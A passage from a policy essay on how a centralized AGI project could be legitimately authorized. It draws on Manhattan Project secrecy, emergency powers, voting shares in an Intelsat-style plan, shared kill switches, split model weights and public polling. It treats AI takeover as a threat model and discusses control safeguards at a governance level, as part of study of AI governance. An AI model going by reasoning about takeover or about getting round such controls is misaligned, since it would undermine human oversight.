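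The record of past emergency powers is a better guide to whether narrower powers over AI would be given back. An order that stops a company from releasing a dangerous system resembles a public health order, because the government gains no new technology by issuing it. If the legislature refused to extend the order, the government would be no more able to ignore the refusal than Michigan's governor was.

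### Evidence that could change the assessment

Better historical studies would follow individual powers instead of declarations of emergency, and record whether each power ended on schedule, ended late or became ordinary law. They would also compare countries that faced similar crises but gave their executives different powers. If the countries that granted sweeping powers did no worse afterwards, critics should worry less about emergency rule in general. If those countries declined more even with independent courts and active legislatures, supporters of a centralized project should stop counting on such safeguards to make it temporary.

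Experience with AI itself would be better evidence. Suppose a government used an emergency order to block an AI release, the legislature voted against renewing the order, and officials gave it up even though they wanted to keep it. A few cases like this would be good evidence that governments can use narrow powers over AI and then return them. It would be evidence against this if officials renewed such orders after the danger had passed, or used them against companies that had merely criticized the government.

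The case for a centralized project depends more on who could stop it than on whether past emergency powers were given back. A reader could reasonably fear such a project less if its AI systems stayed only slightly more capable than those available to courts and legislatures, and if using force at home still required the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and police officers. If the gap in capability widened, or if a few people could direct automated forces without anyone else's help, even a perfect record of returning emergency powers would offer little reassurance.

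## What the Manhattan Project shows about secrecy and approval after the fact

People cite the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, both for and against a centralized AI project. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* cites it to argue that policymakers facing superintelligence do not have time for long interagency reviews or public comment periods. ZNetwork's *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* argues that such secrecy erodes public trust and weakens democracy. The history offers some support for both arguments. The project went from approval to a working bomb in little more than three years, partly because hardly anyone who could have stopped it knew what it was.

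### Who authorized the bomb

President Roosevelt decided to build the bomb. In a short note dated 11 March 1942, he told Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research, to go ahead and demanded "absolute secrecy" (the note is reproduced in the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*). Officials came to read this demand as an order to hide even the fact that there was a secret.

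Officials first paid for the Manhattan Project with money that Congress had approved for other purposes, such as money in the Army Corps of Engineers' budget. By 1944 that was no longer enough. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson explains how War Secretary Henry Stimson and his colleagues asked a few congressional leaders to hide $800 million in a military spending bill, under the heading "expediting production". Seven or eight of the 531 members of Congress knew what the money was for. Edmondson searched records of the floor debates and found no one who had questioned it.

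Keeping the secret took constant effort. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Undersecretary of War Robert Patterson (1945) told Stimson that the project employed 120,000 people and that members of Congress were growing restless. The War Department had refused to let a Senate committee led by Harry Truman visit the plant in Washington State. It had just told a House subcommittee in closed session that it had spent $1.2 billion, but had declined to answer several other questions.

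Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who investigated military waste, was harder to put off. He had heard that a barrel of the new material could destroy Berlin and keep it burning for a year, and he threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson recommended showing him what the land, housing and roads had cost. He thought this would satisfy Engel for the time being, and it apparently did. Engel and a few colleagues toured the Tennessee site after Truman became president and approved the trip.

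Wellerstein explains that the project's leaders worried about people like Engel because Congress could stop the project by cutting its funding or forcing a public debate. The Germans probably couldn't stop it, even if they found out about the bomb. So the secrecy kept information from the enemy, and it also protected the project from a decision that Congress had the right to make.

Leaders of both parties had agreed to the Manhattan Project during a war that most Americans supported, so it had more authorization than the planner has. But the other legislators voted for a budget line whose wording concealed its purpose. Their votes were not consent to the project, even though their leaders knew what the money was for.

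Truman had dropped his committee's inquiry at Stimson's request. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he first learned of the project after Roosevelt died in April 1945, although he had been vice president since January. A new president could have reconsidered the policy, but he had less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the plants were already running. There is very little documentary evidence that Truman ever actively decided to drop the bombs, according to the historical site Not Even Past, but he certainly did not stop a process that already had enormous momentum.

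### The Quebec Agreement

One outside government, Britain's, did have a say. Britain had started its own bomb research before the United States and wanted to work together. In August 1943, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill secretly agreed in Quebec never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it without each other's consent. On 4 July 1945, British representatives formally consented to using the bomb against Japan.

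The British took their rights seriously. Wellerstein describes a meeting four days before Hiroshima at which the Americans wanted to discuss publishing a history of the project. The agreement required British assent, and the British resisted strongly.

A supporter of a multinational AI project could point to this as a working veto between allies, loosely similar to the shutdown switches in MacAskill's plan. But two leaders had made the agreement without telling their legislatures, and Canada, which supplied uranium and had a seat on the joint committee, had no veto over the bomb's use. Secrecy also made the agreement easy to undo. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members had never heard of it, passed a law that ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain. Britain gave up its veto in January 1948.

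### Dissent inside the project

Some of the scientists objected to how the government planned to use the bomb. In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, warned that if the United States used the bomb in a surprise attack on Japan, it would lose the world's trust and start an arms race. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from many countries.

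Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Stimson, so he left it with an aide. The Interim Committee, a group of officials advising on atomic policy, had already recommended using the bomb against Japan without warning. It asked its panel of four physicists about a demonstration. They replied that they could think of none likely to end the war, and that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions. The physicists were applying Estlund's distinction between experts and bosses to themselves. Congress and the voters did have political authority over such questions, but they could not discuss a weapon they did not know existed.

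The following month Leo Szilard, one of the first scientists to urge Roosevelt to study the bomb, collected 70 signatures, including his own, on a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it until 1 August and then passed it to Stimson's office, and Truman probably never saw it.

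The dissenters did not speak for all the project's scientists. A poll of 150 Chicago scientists that July found 46 percent in favour of "a military demonstration in Japan" followed by a new chance to surrender, a phrase that could mean almost anything from a harmless explosion to an attack on a base. Only 15 percent wanted the bomb used in the most militarily effective way. Edward Teller, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, refused to sign the petition. In a letter Wellerstein reproduces, he told Szilard that combat use might even be the best way to convince people that another war would be fatal. He felt entitled to take up only the cause of lifting the secrecy, at least on the broad issues.

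### The risk of igniting the atmosphere

The scientists also faced a safety question much like the one about AI takeover. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy released could heat the surrounding air and make it fuse too, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

A nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere only if burning air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. Hans Bethe, who led theoretical work at Los Alamos, estimated that such a chain reaction was very unlikely. But *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the scientists could not rule it out completely before the first test, codenamed Trinity.

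The best-known calculation is a report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would react about as readily as their physical size allowed. They then worked out a safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

A fusion reaction in the air dies out if the ratio of energy lost to energy produced is above 1. The calculated ratio stayed above 1, though it fell to about 1.6 at a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees. Actual explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees.

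The report concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But it left open a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way, and called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Physicists at Oak Ridge made the missing measurements in the 1950s and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the government wanted the data.

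Häggström compares the report's final sentence with OpenAI's statement on releasing GPT-4 in 2023 that "further research is needed" on whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. The wording is similar, but he describes the report as if the project's leaders had it before Trinity. It dates from August 1946, a year after the test. On The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Wellerstein mentions an earlier report from 1943, which he has not been able to see, so it isn't clear what written analysis existed when the scientists went ahead.

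Accounts of the risk often cite a figure of three in a million. It comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had led the Chicago laboratory. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her as writing that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe rejected any such number, writing in 1976 that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

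Bethe was right about the physics, and nobody has produced a wartime calculation that yields Buck's figure. But if Compton did use it as a threshold, he was setting a Faust parameter for the whole world. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million would amount to

0.000003 × 2.3 billion = 6,900 deaths

on average. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* describes how Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, decided to press ahead while they tried to quantify the danger, because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. James Conant, a senior official who attended the test, also knew about the question, since he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire. There is no good evidence that anyone put it to Roosevelt or Truman. Hitler, on the other hand, had apparently heard about it.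 His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the idea of ruling a glowing star.

The ignition story is therefore an uncomfortable precedent for both sides. The experts were right, and a public debate might have spread a groundless fear, but no outsider could check their reasoning. In 1946 the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman, who worried that an underwater test might ignite the sea, wrote that the argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider.

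Trinity also exposed people to a real danger by scattering radioactive debris over thousands of square miles of New Mexico. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019), infant death rates downwind fell steadily between 1940 and 1960 except in 1945, when they rose sharply, especially in the three months after the test. When a local health worker raised the alarm in 1947, the weapons program's radiation experts misrepresented the state's unpublished data. Secrecy kept residents from objecting to the risk beforehand and later made it harder for them to find out what had happened to them.

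### What Congress and the public approved later

The public learned of the project on 6 August 1945, when Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima. Six days later the government published the Smyth Report, an account of the project's organization and general science that left out the most sensitive engineering. Truman had decided to release it only after both bombings. In a Gallup poll that month, 85 percent of Americans approved of using the bombs.

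Congress then spent a year deciding what to do with the technology. The War Department supported a bill that many scientists thought would give the military too much power, and scientists who had built the bombs organized against it. One of their groups became the Federation of American Scientists (2026), which dates its founding to November 1945. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It put five civilian commissioners in charge, rather than the military, and created a joint committee of Congress to oversee them.

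The act gave elected officials far more control than they had during the war, but it also made much of the secrecy permanent. It classified nearly all information about making atomic weapons as *restricted data* by default and allowed the death penalty for some disclosures. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) credits the Manhattan Project with pioneering or refining practices that later secret programs copied, including hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

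In June 1946 the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed to other countries that an international authority own or manage the world's dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines onward. Under his plan, no country could veto punishment for violations, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and inspections later. At the end of the year the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviets could block it in the Security Council, and they tested their own bomb in 1949.

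Historians disagree about whether any plan could have succeeded, given how little Stalin trusted the Americans. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to be open with other countries before an arms race began, but he persuaded neither. By 1946 the United States was asking the Soviet Union to accept inspections while only the United States had the bomb. The founders of an AI project who plan to share control after they succeed would be making much the same request.

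### Whether later approval can legitimize a secret decision

Approval after the fact sometimes confers authority. If an employee signs a contract without permission, the employer can ratify it later and is then bound by it. In 1861 President Lincoln expanded the army and spent money without authority from Congress, which approved his military orders that August. But in the law of agency, ratification normally counts only if the person ratifying knows the important facts and is free to refuse.

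By that standard, the 1946 act gave the continuing atomic program a fairly good claim to legitimacy under American law. Congress knew roughly what the program was and could have closed it. But Congress never voted on whether the government should have built the bomb in secret or dropped it on two cities, and no later vote could have reversed either decision. The Gallup result shows popular support, which Simmons distinguishes from legitimacy. The people in Japan who suffered most from the bombing had no part in the act or the poll.

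Later approval also comes only from people who survived the gamble. If the atmosphere had ignited, there would have been no Congress to complain. In the planner's example, the project avoids both catastrophes in 78 cases out of 100, and a grateful legislature might well ratify it. In the 12 cases that end in autocracy, the ruler could stage an approval. The planner can therefore expect something that looks like approval in

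78 + 12 = 90 cases out of 100

whether or not creating the project was a reasonable decision. About 13 percent of those approvals would be fraudulent, and the 10 cases that end in AI takeover would produce no verdict at all.

A supporter could reply that the prospect of a later vote still makes officials more careful. It does if they expect to lose office or go to prison when the vote goes against them, but not if they expect their project to be strong enough by then to ignore the result.

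### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The comparison already influences policy. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, nuclear policy scholar Rebecca Gibbons (2026) notes that in 2024 a congressional commission on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and that in 2025 the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy in the wrong direction.

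In one example, about command, she compares the president's sole authority over a nuclear launch with the position of the heads of AI companies, who also make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people. She finds the comparison helpful as a warning against giving individuals so much responsibility. But a launch kills people directly, within about half an hour, whereas a released AI model does its harm later, when other people misuse it. A command system designed to control one decision at one moment would miss most of that danger.

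In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) complains more broadly that people tend to choose historical analogies with reassuring endings. The Manhattan Project has such an ending, at least for Americans. The atmosphere did not burn, civilians took over from the army, and the United States remained a democracy. But one good outcome is little evidence of how likely that outcome was. Atomic bombs also could never have run the country for Groves the way an AGI might for a project's director.

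*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 works, defends comparisons between nuclear technology and AI as useful for policy even when the technologies differ substantially. That seems right for questions about oversight, because how an official gets money past a legislature, or why a warning fails to reach the president, has little to do with whether the project is building a bomb or an AI.

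### Oversight inside a secret AI project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) tries to correct some of these failures. She points out that the Interim Committee's four physicists were not full members and their advice was not binding. In her design, Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the legal power to forbid the project from training or using a model. Before each major stage, the engineers would have to present evidence that it was safe to continue, and continuing would require approval by a supermajority of the board.

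Any member of the technical staff could trigger a short pause, but a longer one would need approval from more senior people. Employees who disagreed with a decision could appeal to a panel, ideally drawn from outside their chain of command, with someone else representing them to protect their anonymity. The panel would have to try to resolve the dispute, not just record it. A special inspector general could audit the project. An inspector general in the Defense Department already has to report to Congress twice a year, and the public normally sees the reports within 60 days, except for anything that would endanger national security.

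Under these rules, Bethe would have had to make his case on the ignition question to a board that could refuse him, and the board might have demanded measurements of nitrogen fusion before Trinity. That could have delayed the test over a danger that turned out not to exist, which is a real drawback of the system. The rules would also have left the decision to people whom Congress had authorized to make it.

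They would have done much less for Franck and Szilard. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to judge only technical safety, as far as possible, and to leave strategic decisions to the rest of government, partly to keep the board from becoming too powerful. But the Chicago scientists objected to what the government meant to do with the bomb, not to its technical safety. An engineer who discovered that an AI project was preparing to help the president stay in office would have a similar complaint, and would need a way to reach legislators and courts that does not depend on the project's leaders. Hastings-Woodhouse says that the risks of concentrated power deserve serious attention but leaves them outside the scope of her paper.

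### Which secrets security requires

The United States had a good reason to hide the Manhattan Project's existence. In 1942 nobody knew whether a bomb would work, and Germany would have taken a public American program as a sign that one was worth trying to build. This reason hardly applies to AGI, which several companies are openly trying to build. Rivals could also spot a national project from its data centres, its electricity use and the researchers who stopped publishing.

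The secret leaked even during the war. Officials investigated more than 1,500 leaks, and Wellerstein describes seven visiting Indian scientists who asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee and claimed to have deduced what the Americans were doing. Soviet spies were sending detailed reports from inside Los Alamos, and in early 1945 Stalin knew more about the bomb than the American vice president did.

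An AI project would still have to keep some things secret, such as its model weights and any full description of how a model designs weapons. But it could do that and still disclose what the project is for and who controls it.

| Information | Who should have it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, training methods and security defences | Staff who need them, and cleared inspectors | Thieves could copy or attack the system |
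| Detailed results of tests for dangerous abilities | Also cleared legislators, with a public summary | The details could help attackers, but the overall risk affects everyone |
| The project's existence and total cost | Everyone | Rivals will probably find out anyway, and voters are paying |
| Its aims and the limits on its use | Everyone | People cannot authorize a purpose they do not know |
| Who commands it, whom its AI systems obey and who can shut it down | Everyone, apart from details that would help a saboteur | These facts determine whether it could become an autocracy |

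The main argument against this much openness is that it might provoke other countries, particularly China, whose reactions Hadshar and Davidson feared. But a rival that discovered a hidden project would have reason to assume the worst about its aims. Publishing enforceable limits on the project could at least give other governments something to check.

Partial openness can also mislead. The War Department could have given Engel an accurate account of its spending on land, housing and roads without revealing that he was helping to pay for an atomic bomb.

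## How broad authorization could be obtained

A government that published a project's purpose, cost and chain of command would still have to ask people whether they wanted it. It could ask a legislature, the voters, other governments or a random sample of the public. Each of these methods either leaves out some of the people the project would endanger, gives people too little time to understand it, works slowly or produces no binding decision, so a broad mandate would probably have to combine several.

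### Six ways to ask

| Mechanism | Who takes part | How informed the choice is | Time taken | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | One country's voters, through legislators | Anything from long hearings to almost no reading time | One day (US banking law, 1933) to years | Either chamber, the president, or usually 41 senators |
| Constitutional amendment (US) | The same voters, through Congress and the states | Usually a long public debate | 100 days (voting age, 1971) to never | 13 of the 50 states, or just over a third of either chamber |
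| Referendum | One country's adult citizens | Depends on the campaign | A few months (Austria, 1978) | Most voters, or a government that declines to hold one |
| Treaty | Governments that join, and often their legislatures | Negotiators know a lot, the public much less | 20 months (nuclear non-proliferation, 1968–70) to never | Any country the treaty requires, or 34 US senators |
| UN Security Council mandate | 15 governments, whose decision binds every member state | Diplomats decide, with little public debate | 17 days (terrorist financing, 2001) | Any of the five permanent members |
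| Citizens' assembly | A random sample of the public | Weeks of evidence and discussion | About ten weeks (Global Assembly, 2021) | Nobody, but no government has to obey it |

The fastest ways to obtain authorization tend to leave legislators the least informed. When Congress passed its emergency banking law on 9 March 1933, most members of the House had only heard the bill read aloud. A centralized AI project approved that way would be legally authorized, but legislators would hardly have known what they were approving. The states ratified the amendment lowering the voting age in 100 days because almost nobody objected. An amendment on AI would be more divisive, and the thirteen smallest states, with less than 5 percent of the US population, could block it.

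Austria held a referendum on a dangerous technology in November 1978. The country had already built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and 50.5 percent of voters, a margin of about 30,000 votes, decided not to switch it on. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people probably voted against him rather than the reactor. Even so, parliament banned nuclear power the following month, and the plant never opened. The United States has no procedure for a national referendum, so Americans could hold only an advisory vote or a series of state votes.

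Only a treaty or a UN mandate could bind other countries. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force thirty years later, because 44 named states must all ratify it first. The Security Council can move faster. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered every member state to criminalize the financing of terrorism. But 15 governments made that rule for the whole world, and they left terrorism undefined, which made it easier for governments to use the rule against their opponents. A mandate for an AI project would also need both the United States and China to agree, or at least abstain.

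Citizens' assemblies can include people whose governments do not represent them. In late 2021 the Global Assembly brought together 100 people, chosen by a lottery weighted by population, to discuss the climate online for 68 hours. They presented a declaration at that year's UN climate summit, whose delegates had no duty to respond. An assembly on AI chosen the same way would include about four Americans.

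Ireland used a referendum to give a citizens' assembly's work legal effect. From November 2016, 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chair heard evidence on abortion over five weekends and recommended legalizing it. The government put a constitutional change to the voters in May 2018, and 66.4 percent approved. France's climate convention shows what can happen without a binding vote. President Macron promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them, and the 150 members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

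### Public input at AI companies

AI companies have also asked the public for advice. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results and later added one of the resulting principles, about respect for people with disabilities, to the rules for its commercial models. Also in 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design democratic procedures for deciding how AI should behave. Meta held a forum on chatbots with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

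These exercises show that large groups can discuss fairly technical choices about AI. They do not authorize anyone to build AGI, because the companies asked how their products should behave, not whether to develop them or who should control them. The companies also chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. A government that ran a similar exercise for a centralized project would be just as free to ignore the results.

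*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests that companies could develop AGI within a framework set by government while encouraging people around the world to buy shares. This could spread the profits and make foreign governments less fearful. But shareholders have influence in proportion to how much they invest, so people too poor to buy shares would have no part in authorizing the project.

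### Voting in the Intelsat-style plan

MacAskill's plan, published by Forethought, allocates votes in proportion to equity. The United States would get 52 percent, the other eight founders would share 15 percent, and countries in good standing would share 10 percent. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale to other countries and to companies.

Suppose that all of this equity carries votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States would then be short by

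66.7 − 52 = 14.7 points

and the other eight founders have 15 between them. If all eight agreed, the proposal would pass with 67 percent. If a single founder with an average stake of 1.9 points refused, it would fall to about 65 percent, and the Americans would need votes from elsewhere. Any four founders could also block a major decision, because only five would be left in favour. But everyone other than the United States has only 48 percent, so they could never pass one without it.

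Under the plan, companies' shares carry no votes. MacAskill also lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, which suggests that non-members in good standing would not vote either. Excluding both groups' shares raises the American percentage of the votes.

| Who votes | Total votes | US share | Votes the US needs from others for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equity | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
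| All except countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All except companies, if they buy the whole 23 percent | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The last row may also describe the project's first months, since outsiders would buy their equity in stages. Unless unsold shares counted in the total, the United States would begin with more than two thirds of the votes. Only the rule about six founders would then restrain it, and the draft treaty in the plan's appendix leaves that rule out. Under that draft, the United States could choose the company that builds the AGI, decide when to deploy it and amend the treaty without anyone else's agreement.

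The list of major decisions also omits starting or pausing a training run, though it covers deployment, the release of model weights and limits on what the AI is aligned to. A safety policy that members would adopt by a two-thirds vote might set conditions for both. Otherwise the United States alone would decide whether to pause, and MacAskill considers the ability to pause one of the main reasons for having the project.

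The American advantage is deliberate. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes giving other countries influence over only a few decisions, to make the plan more feasible and less bureaucratic. The original Intelsat worked similarly. Under its interim agreements, Forethought reports, important decisions needed 12.5 points of votes beyond the American share, and for some of them the requirement dropped to 8.5 if members had not agreed after 60 days. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. That is encouraging, although the Americans knew they would soon have to renegotiate.

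### Kill switches, split weights and the interim term

The plan includes three safeguards in case the United States tries to take over. The founders would share the kill switches for the project's data centres, half of which would be on American soil. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require six founders together. The treaty would also be temporary.

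The switches would place the strongest limit on what people had authorized, because a parliament that withdrew its approval might be able to enforce its decision. But troops could surround a data centre before anyone abroad used a switch, and a switch wouldn't affect copies of the model elsewhere. The plan also doesn't specify whether one leader could shut everything down. If so, a reckless or corrupt leader in any of nine countries could threaten to do so. If several had to agree, the Americans would only need to persuade or intimidate enough of them to block a shutdown.

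Splitting the key to encrypted weights is a standard technique. Designers can hide the key in a mathematical curve that takes six points to determine and give each founder one point, so that six founders can reconstruct the key and five learn nothing about it. But a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so once six founders had unlocked the weights for ordinary use, whoever controlled the machines might copy them. The contractor's engineers would also know how to train a similar model. MacAskill's examples of possible contractors are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all of which do much of their work in the United States.

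Forethought defends a temporary arrangement by arguing that people will design a better permanent one after more thought and with help from AGI. But the project would control the AGI providing that help. The draft treaty also has no provision for a failure to agree on a permanent arrangement. If the interim rules then stayed in force, the United States could keep its position by rejecting every alternative.

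These safeguards would count as limits on a mandate only if outsiders could test them. For instance, founders could hold unannounced shutdown drills and stop the project if a data centre stayed on.

### What people say they want

No published survey seems to have asked people whether they would accept a higher risk of autocracy in return for a lower risk of AI takeover. The closest is a survey by RAND, a policy research organization, reported in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026). In March and April 2025, RAND asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose one of the arrangements on offer, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership, ahead of private firms or the US government alone.

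Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as meaning no opinion. It could equally mean distrust of every option, which would be a problem for any project. A follow-up question could easily have distinguished the two, but the survey did not ask one.

Another survey suggests that Americans take both dangers seriously. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) polled 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. It asked whether various risks were good reasons not to develop superhuman AI. Sixty-six percent said that AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason, and 65 percent said the same of power becoming concentrated in whoever creates it. Respondents rated each risk separately, so the similar figures do not show that they would accept as much of one risk as of the other.

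Polls on concentrated power are not encouraging for the planner. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), a February poll of 1,004 likely voters, 66 percent agreed that decisions about AI's role in society should require "democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree", and 10 percent disagreed. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 45 percent opposed using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply with the government, and 35 percent supported it. That poll was taken during a dispute over the military's use of Anthropic's models, so respondents may have been thinking more about surveillance and weapons than about safety.

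People also distinguish between owning the industry and running it. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* reports a poll in which 69 percent supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. But the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) concludes that voters want the government to protect them, not to run the industry. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found scepticism about government policy across age groups and education levels.

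Support for slowing down is much broader. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67 percent favoured a temporary pause on systems that outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) found in a June poll of 1,007 likely voters that 82 percent agreed companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. In the same poll, 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The question did not specify who would hold the switch, which is what the dispute over legitimacy is about.

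Survey answers like these depend heavily on the alternatives offered. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 57 percent of voters preferred banning local data centres to allowing them with no rules for AI, but only 38 percent preferred a ban to allowing them with safety rules. Voters also preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred required safeguards to a ban by 66 to 21. A government could therefore manufacture a majority for a centralized project by offering only an unregulated race as the alternative.

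Most of these polls used online panels, and groups with a position on AI paid for several of them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), which used a more carefully drawn random sample, found similar views but more indecision. Sixty-five percent of American adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52 percent chose the federal government, 15 percent the states, and a third were not sure.

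There is less evidence on whether people elsewhere would accept American leadership. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 percent trusted the European Union, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. The AI Policy Institute found that Americans supported working with other countries on shared safety standards by 55 percent to 26 percent, even after reading that this could give foreign governments influence over American companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025 in many of the 30 countries surveyed. So a global electorate might be more willing to take risks with AI than the American one.

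A useful survey on this tradeoff would give respondents the probabilities of AI takeover and of autocracy, both with and without the project. It would also include gatekeeping regulation as an option and vary the probabilities between respondents. The results would show roughly how much extra risk of autocracy people would accept for each percentage point reduction in takeover risk. The planner could use them to help decide how to weigh the two risks, but a sample of 2,000 respondents cannot authorize anything on behalf of everyone else.

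### The superintelligence statement and the data centre votes

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which appears in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". According to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the statement had more than 50,000 signatories soon after its launch, including five Nobel laureates and prominent figures from the political left and right.

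The two conditions correspond closely to justification and legitimacy. Neither a scientific consensus that the technology is safe nor public support would be enough alone. But the statement does not define "strong" or say which public it means. A 60 percent vote in the United States might satisfy some signatories, while others might want majorities in most countries. Because people chose whether to sign, the signatures show how wide the coalition is but not what most people think. In a 2026 Future of Life Institute poll on a similar proposal, 69 percent agreed, 9 percent disagreed and 24 percent were not sure.

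Americans have also voted on AI's physical infrastructure. On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them (Political Wire, November 2026). Capital B (November 2026) reports that opponents were worried about utility bills, water and air pollution, and that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Few of these voters were deciding about AI takeover or autocracy, and someone who rejects a data centre next door might accept one in the next state. Still, the votes show that people can refuse AI projects through ordinary local democracy. A government that wanted to build a centralized project's data centres in these places would have to win residents over or overrule them.

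### The UN dialogue and the Manchester Compact

The UN's dialogue on AI governance is one international forum that could take up the question of authorization. Its founding resolution scheduled the first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The resolution excludes military uses, so an AGI project with obvious military value would fall partly outside the dialogue's scope. The reports of the UN's 40-member scientific panel may inform policy but not prescribe it.

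The second forum is the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa. The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes some of the largest countries missing from MacAskill's founding group, but its agreements depend on consensus and normally have no legal force.

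The compact's central principle, that humans should stay in control of AI, also leaves open the hardest question, which is who those humans should be. An AI project run by a dictator would satisfy the principle. To help with authorization, the compact would have to address who holds control, for example by requiring any state that builds AGI to publish who commands it and to let other members verify this.

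### Whether authorization would come too late

Supporters of faster action can reply that all of this takes too long. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years. If Christiano's warning was right, a takeover could happen before an eighteen-month process like Ireland's finished.

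The cost of waiting depends on when the danger arrives. Suppose the planner's 20 percent risk of takeover is spread evenly over ten years, or 2 points a year, and the project would halve it. A year spent on a vote then costs

2 × 1/2 = 1 point

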